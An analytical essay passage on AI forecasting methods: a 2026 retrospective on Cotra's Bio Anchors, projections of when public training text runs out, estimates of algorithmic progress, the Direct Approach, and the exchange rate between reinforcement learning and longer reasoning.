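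*Fermi estimate of future training runs* assigns a larger data coefficient, K, to tasks with rare or poor feedback instead of using a separate horizon term, H. Its estimates for a brain-sized model still range from 10¹² to 10²⁶ data points, so moving the uncertainty from H to K does not reduce it.

### What went wrong by 2026

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, judges this about twenty years too late. Transformative AI had not arrived by then, so the judgement is based on newer expectations rather than a known date. The retrospective attributes the error mainly to growth in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model, using data from Epoch.

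| Growth per year | Forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute available for a training run | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The 2.8 is the forecast total divided by the forecast for algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall. The forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate, but they left out the trend towards longer training runs.

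Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study of image classifiers. In that study, the compute needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, so efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers cannot optimize directly for a task no system can yet do. Even without that adjustment, her estimate would have been well below 3.0 times a year. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching that old classifier.

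An error in the exchange rate changes how much compute is required, and an error in the growth rate changes how long each part of the increase takes. The table shows both errors in years, assuming constant growth. In Cotra's model, growth slows over time, so the delays would be longer.

| Increase in required compute | Years at 3.6 times a year | Years at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times (Hilton's correction) | 1.8 | 1.0 |
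| 420 times (largest correction above) | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| 10 million times (short to long median) | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 trillion times (the whole gap, roughly) | 21.6 | 11.7 |

The growth error shifts the forecast by about ten years over the whole gap, far more than the Chinchilla correction does. Moving from the short-horizon version to the long-horizon one delays the result by 7 to 13 years, so *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* goes too far in claiming that the choice of horizon hardly matters by comparison. The choice had little effect on the overall forecast because Cotra spread her weight across all the versions, and the high and low estimates roughly cancelled out.

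The retrospective also treats the short version as ruled out, on the grounds that AI systems can already complete tasks that take people hours without having become transformative. This confuses two meanings of "horizon". METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a finished model can complete, whereas Cotra's H is the amount of experience that goes into one data point during training. A model trained mostly on next-token prediction may still complete tasks lasting hours. Cotra allowed for this when she suggested that skills learned over short horizons might carry over to longer ones. METR's results therefore can't be used to estimate H directly.

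The corrected growth rates don't test the exchange rate either. When Crox put them into the later version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030, but that calculation keeps the original kind of compute requirement. If the requirement is wrong by several orders of magnitude, the date is wrong too. Errors in the growth rates and the requirement also overlap, because a better split between parameters and tokens is a form of algorithmic progress. It lowers the compute needed for a given loss but raises the requirement in a forecast that fixes the number of parameters.

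## What else do forecasters infer from these exchange rates?

Bio Anchors used a scaling law to turn a model size into a compute requirement. Forecasters have also used scaling laws to estimate when developers will run out of public text, how quickly training methods improve, and how much compute it would take to imitate human writing. A more recent calculation concerns the exchange rate between reinforcement learning and longer reasoning.

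### When public text runs out

With compute C and r training tokens per parameter, a training run needs

D = √(r C / 6)

tokens, because C = 6ND and N = D / r. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared this demand with the supply of public human-written text. In their 2024 revision, they set r to 20 and gave the result equal weight with an extrapolation of past dataset growth, which was about 2.4 times a year.

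They estimated the supply by multiplying roughly 250 billion web pages by 7,000 bytes of text per page and dividing by 4 bytes per token. After accounting for the uncertainty in each number, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens. They judged 10% to 40% of that text good enough for training, then multiplied the usable part by 3 to 5 because developers can repeat it. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. They expected demand to catch up with supply in 2028 (80% interval 2026 to 2032), at about 400 trillion tokens.

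Solving the formula for compute shows that a stock of S tokens is enough for a run of 6S² / r FLOP, so the date depends on the ratio r.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute at which a run uses 400 trillion tokens | Projected year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
| 100 | 9.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2027 |
| 2,000 | 4.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

The years come from Villalobos and colleagues. For the middle row, they estimate compute of 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which corresponds to a stock of about 320 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, each fivefold increase in the ratio makes the date one year earlier. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If compute grows fivefold a year from there, it will reach the figure in the first row in 2.8 years.

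The third scenario did not come true. No language dataset in Epoch AI's table, which runs to August 2025, exceeds 36 trillion tokens, apart from one outlier of 150 trillion. The table also shows how far actual ratios of tokens to parameters are from 20. The third column below is calculated from each model's compute using the formula with r = 20.

| Model | Training compute | Tokens at r = 20 | Tokens used | Implied over-training |
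|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 11 trillion | 16 trillion | 2 times |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 trillion | 30 trillion | 5 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 trillion | 15 trillion | 20 times |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 trillion | 36 trillion | 80 times |

The last column is the square of the ratio of tokens used to tokens predicted, so for mixture-of-experts models it refers to active parameters. The two runs with the most compute were the least over-trained, which supports using 20 to 100 tokens per parameter to forecast the largest runs. Villalobos and colleagues also modelled a developer who maximizes profit. In that model, the best ratio ranged from about 20 to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, depending on how strongly demand responds to quality and price.

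The weakest part of the forecast is its estimate of S, the stock of text. Because S is squared in the formula, a tenfold error in S changes the compute the data can support a hundredfold, while the same error in r changes it only tenfold. The original 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The team later raised its estimate of that text fivefold because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and papers. It raised the estimate by another factor of 2 to 5 to allow for training on the same text more than once.

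The stock of human text may also grow more slowly than the web does. Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, ran an AI detector on English pages from a large web archive. It found signs of AI authorship in 35% of the pages in its July 2026 sample that were dated after the release of ChatGPT (*Methodology*, 2026). Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date, and the detector's threshold also caught text that people had written with some help from AI. Web growth has little effect on the forecast, since Villalobos and colleagues assumed it was at most 10% a year.

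After running out of fresh text, developers could still make progress for a while by enlarging their models. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants, an infinitely large model trained on 300 trillion tokens has about half the reducible loss of a compute-optimal model trained on the same amount of text. With unlimited text, compute-optimal scaling would need about 56 times the compute to achieve the same reduction. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that enlarging models could provide a gain equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute under compute-optimal scaling. They estimate that this would take 100 to 1,000 times the compute and sustain progress, at a slowing rate, for three to six years.

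Developers can also train on other kinds of data. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates that adding images, video and audio would bring the supply to between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* predicts that finding enough data will be challenging but possible with synthetic text and other media. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, is more pessimistic and predicts that natural text will run out around 2029, about when developers can no longer afford to increase spending at the present pace.

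### How fast methods improve

Effective compute expresses better methods as extra compute. If a new method reaches a certain loss with half the FLOP of an old one, each FLOP now counts double. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the growth of effective compute by adding time to the usual scaling law. In outline, the formula is

L = E + A / (N e^(g_N t))^α + B / (D e^(g_D t))^β

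where t is the time since a base year, and g_N and g_D are the rates at which better methods increase the value of a parameter and a token. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate g_N + g_D. If each parameter becomes worth 1.3 times as much in a year and each token twice as much, a FLOP becomes worth 2.6 times as much.

Their preferred fit gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If progress continued at the 8.4-month rate from 2020 to 2026, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would match one of 3.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP with 2020 methods, a gain of about 380 times. The gain would be 65,000 times with a doubling time of 4.5 months, or 33 times with one of 14.3 months.

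*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), an older study of images, found a similar rate. Its doubling time of 9 months, with an interval of 3.6 to 25 months, is shorter than in the image study that Cotra had used. That doubling time equals a 2.5-fold gain per year, compared with 2.7-fold for Ho and colleagues and 3.0-fold in the later Epoch data that reviewers of Bio Anchors used.

All these estimates attribute any improvement not explained by added compute to better methods, so errors in the scaling law make the estimates wrong too. Suppose a new method lowers the loss from 2.00 to 1.98. That is equivalent to using 1.5 times the compute under the original Chinchilla exponents and a loss floor of 1.69, but 1.9 times under the refitted constants and a floor of 1.82.

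A single growth rate also assumes that a method saves the same share of compute in small and large runs, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some methods save a larger share in large runs. Developers with the most compute gained efficiency by factors in the tens of thousands, while small developers gained at a rate closer to that of hardware progress. Changes that helped more at larger scales include the move from LSTMs, an older kind of network, to transformers, and from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule for splitting compute.

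The refitted constants show why the second change depends on scale. At 1.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, where the two rules nearly agree, switching saves almost no compute. At GPT-3's budget, a developer who switched would need about a third of the compute to reach the same loss, and at 10²⁶ FLOP, about a sixteenth. The amount of "algorithmic progress" attributed to the discovery therefore depends on which run a researcher chooses for the comparison.

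This matters for forecasts in which compute growth slows while methods keep improving. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two simple models of capability, in which A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = A × T, or capability = min(A, T) × T

If A is 100 and T is 10, doubling A doubles capability in the first model but does nothing in the second, because there is too little compute to use better algorithms. An automated research team could then invent methods faster than its employer could benefit from them. The second model is deliberately extreme. The same paper suggests that developers may have found methods that favour large runs because they were working on large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for other kinds of methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes scale-dependent progress as a change in the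 scaling exponent, so the benefit of a new method grows with compute without a sharp limit.

### How much compute human-like text needs

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed an alternative to Bio Anchors that needs no comparison with the brain. Their method, which Epoch AI calls the Direct Approach, is based on how long a text a model can write before an expert can tell that no human wrote it. They argue that if a model can write text as long as a scientific paper without an expert being able to tell, it must be about as competent as the people who write such papers.

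The calculation starts from the reducible loss, L − E. In theory, this equals the KL divergence between human text and the model's predictions, which is the average evidence that one token gives an ideal judge about who wrote the text. A judge who starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence needs odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.2. Since the judge will be wrong one time in ten, the average evidence for the right answer at that point is 0.8 × 2.2, or 1.76 nats. The expected length of text is therefore

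k ≈ 1.76 × s / (L − E)

where s, the "slowdown factor", is the number of times more text a human judge needs than an ideal one.

With the refitted constants, Chinchilla has a reducible loss of 0.157, so an ideal judge would need about 11 tokens. Barnett and Besiroglu asked Epoch staff to estimate s, and the combined estimate has a median of about 53, which raises the length to roughly 600 tokens. The table shows the compute for longer texts under the same assumptions.

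| Text needed to detect the model | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 600 tokens | 6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1,000 tokens | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 tokens | 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| 100,000 tokens | 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP |

For transformative AI, the staff's median estimate of the required length was about 21,000 tokens, which corresponds to 3 × 10³² FLOP. Using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues printed would raise the requirement to about 10³⁵ FLOP, or 400 times as much. This agrees with *Now this is forecasting*, an explanation of the method, which reports that correcting the Chinchilla fit brings the forecast date closer.

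Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound because a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a person. A program can play Go better than any human in a style that experts easily recognise as a machine's. A judge may also spot a model by habits of wording unrelated to the quality of its work. The post introducing the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, presents it as a limit on how hard the task could be and does not assume that developers will train models to copy people exactly. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) recommends calling the output a conditional forecast of an upper bound.

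The bound is very sensitive to two guesses, the slowdown factor (s) and the required length of text. If a judge needs ten times as much text, the compute requirement falls about 400,000-fold. The staff's estimates of s ranged from about 10 at the 15th percentile to 289 at the 85th, a difference that changes the compute requirement by a factor of about 170 million. To narrow this range, Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text word by word and stop once they are 90% sure who wrote it. They considered the required length an even larger source of uncertainty.

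The calculation is also sensitive to error in the fitted floor, E. At 21,000 tokens, the reducible loss has to be about 0.0045, less than a sixth of E's standard error in the refit. If the true floor were 0.01 lower than the fitted one, the model would be 0.0145 above it, and a judge would need less than a third as much text to detect the model. The calculation would then underestimate the compute needed, so the upper bound holds only if the scaling law remains accurate far beyond the training runs used to fit it.

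Epoch AI estimates a date by combining the bound with trends in hardware, spending and methods. Its *Direct Approach interactive model* suggests that, if trends continue, AI with dramatic economic effects will probably arrive within several decades, but warns against reading the output as its authors' overall view.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

Developers can improve a reasoning model by spending more compute on reinforcement learning or by letting the finished model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compared the two using benchmark results OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much compute per answer typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

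If scores rise in a straight line against the logarithm of each kind of compute, the line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so matching the gain from x times the compute per answer takes x² times the training compute. This is much worse than the exchange rate Jones found for the board game Hex, where ten times the training compute replaced about 15 times the compute during play.

Ord attributes the rapid early gains to a very low starting point. If a developer spends 1 FLOP on reinforcement learning for every 10,000 on pre-training, increasing reinforcement learning 10,000-fold only doubles total training compute. Another 10,000-fold increase would multiply that total by about 5,000. He concludes that most further gains from this approach will have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every use.

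Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that longer reasoning is often the more compute-efficient way to improve on tasks a model can already solve. But reinforcement learning can also let a model solve tasks it previously could not solve with any amount of reasoning, and Ord's exchange rate does not include this benefit. *Slowdown After 2028* is less optimistic about reinforcement learning and suggests that current methods may mostly bring out abilities the pre-trained model already has.

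Epoch AI also replies that the price of a given level of performance falls quickly, and estimates that it has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. At those rates, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in cost per answer in about two years at the slow end and eight months at the fast end. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that AI prices have fallen faster than those of any other transformative technology. Falling prices help people who are content with last year's performance more than those who always want the best model, since each new level of performance starts out expensive.

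The weakest assumption in Ord's calculation is that the exchange rate stays the same. The rate is based on a few published curves from early reasoning models, and Epoch AI thinks reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's o1 and o3. The trend may also flatten, because the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning level off at a ceiling. Near that ceiling, even 10,000 times as much compute would improve performance less than Ord's rate implies.

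### From training inputs to measured abilities

Forecasters now often lack the numbers they need for these calculations, because developers of closed models publish neither N nor D. Villalobos and colleagues had no dataset sizes for GPT-4 or Gemini Ultra, so they took outside estimates of training compute, about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and applied the rule of 20 tokens per parameter to get 13 trillion tokens. This estimate assumes the rule, so it can't be used to test it. If the developer had used 80 tokens per parameter, the true number would be about twice as large.

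Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to which model is better. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable model. Better post-training and longer reasoning can raise performance without a larger pre-training run, and the Chinchilla formula accounts for neither.

Many forecasts made in 2026 therefore start from what finished models can do. Some extrapolate METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the time horizon is 8 hours and doubles every four months, it would reach about 170 hours, a working month, after 4.4 doublings, or 18 months. If it doubles every seven months, this would take 31 months. Other forecasts extrapolate an index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks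 on one scale.

Researchers can use these measures without knowing a model's parameters, tokens or compute, and the measures include the combined effects of pre-training, post-training and better methods. Researchers can also check a forecast based on them within months by testing the next model, whereas a forecast of the compute needed for transformative AI may go untested for decades.

But a trend in time horizons or index scores does not show what causes it. Predicting what would happen if chip supplies tightened or text ran out still requires a model that connects inputs to performance. The trend also depends on which tasks the testers chose. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the overall index with 166 points to 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but Fable 5.1 led on software engineering by 167 to 164. An index point has no fixed meaning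 outside the benchmarks, so a forecaster must decide what score would count as transformative, much as Barnett and Besiroglu had to choose a length of text.
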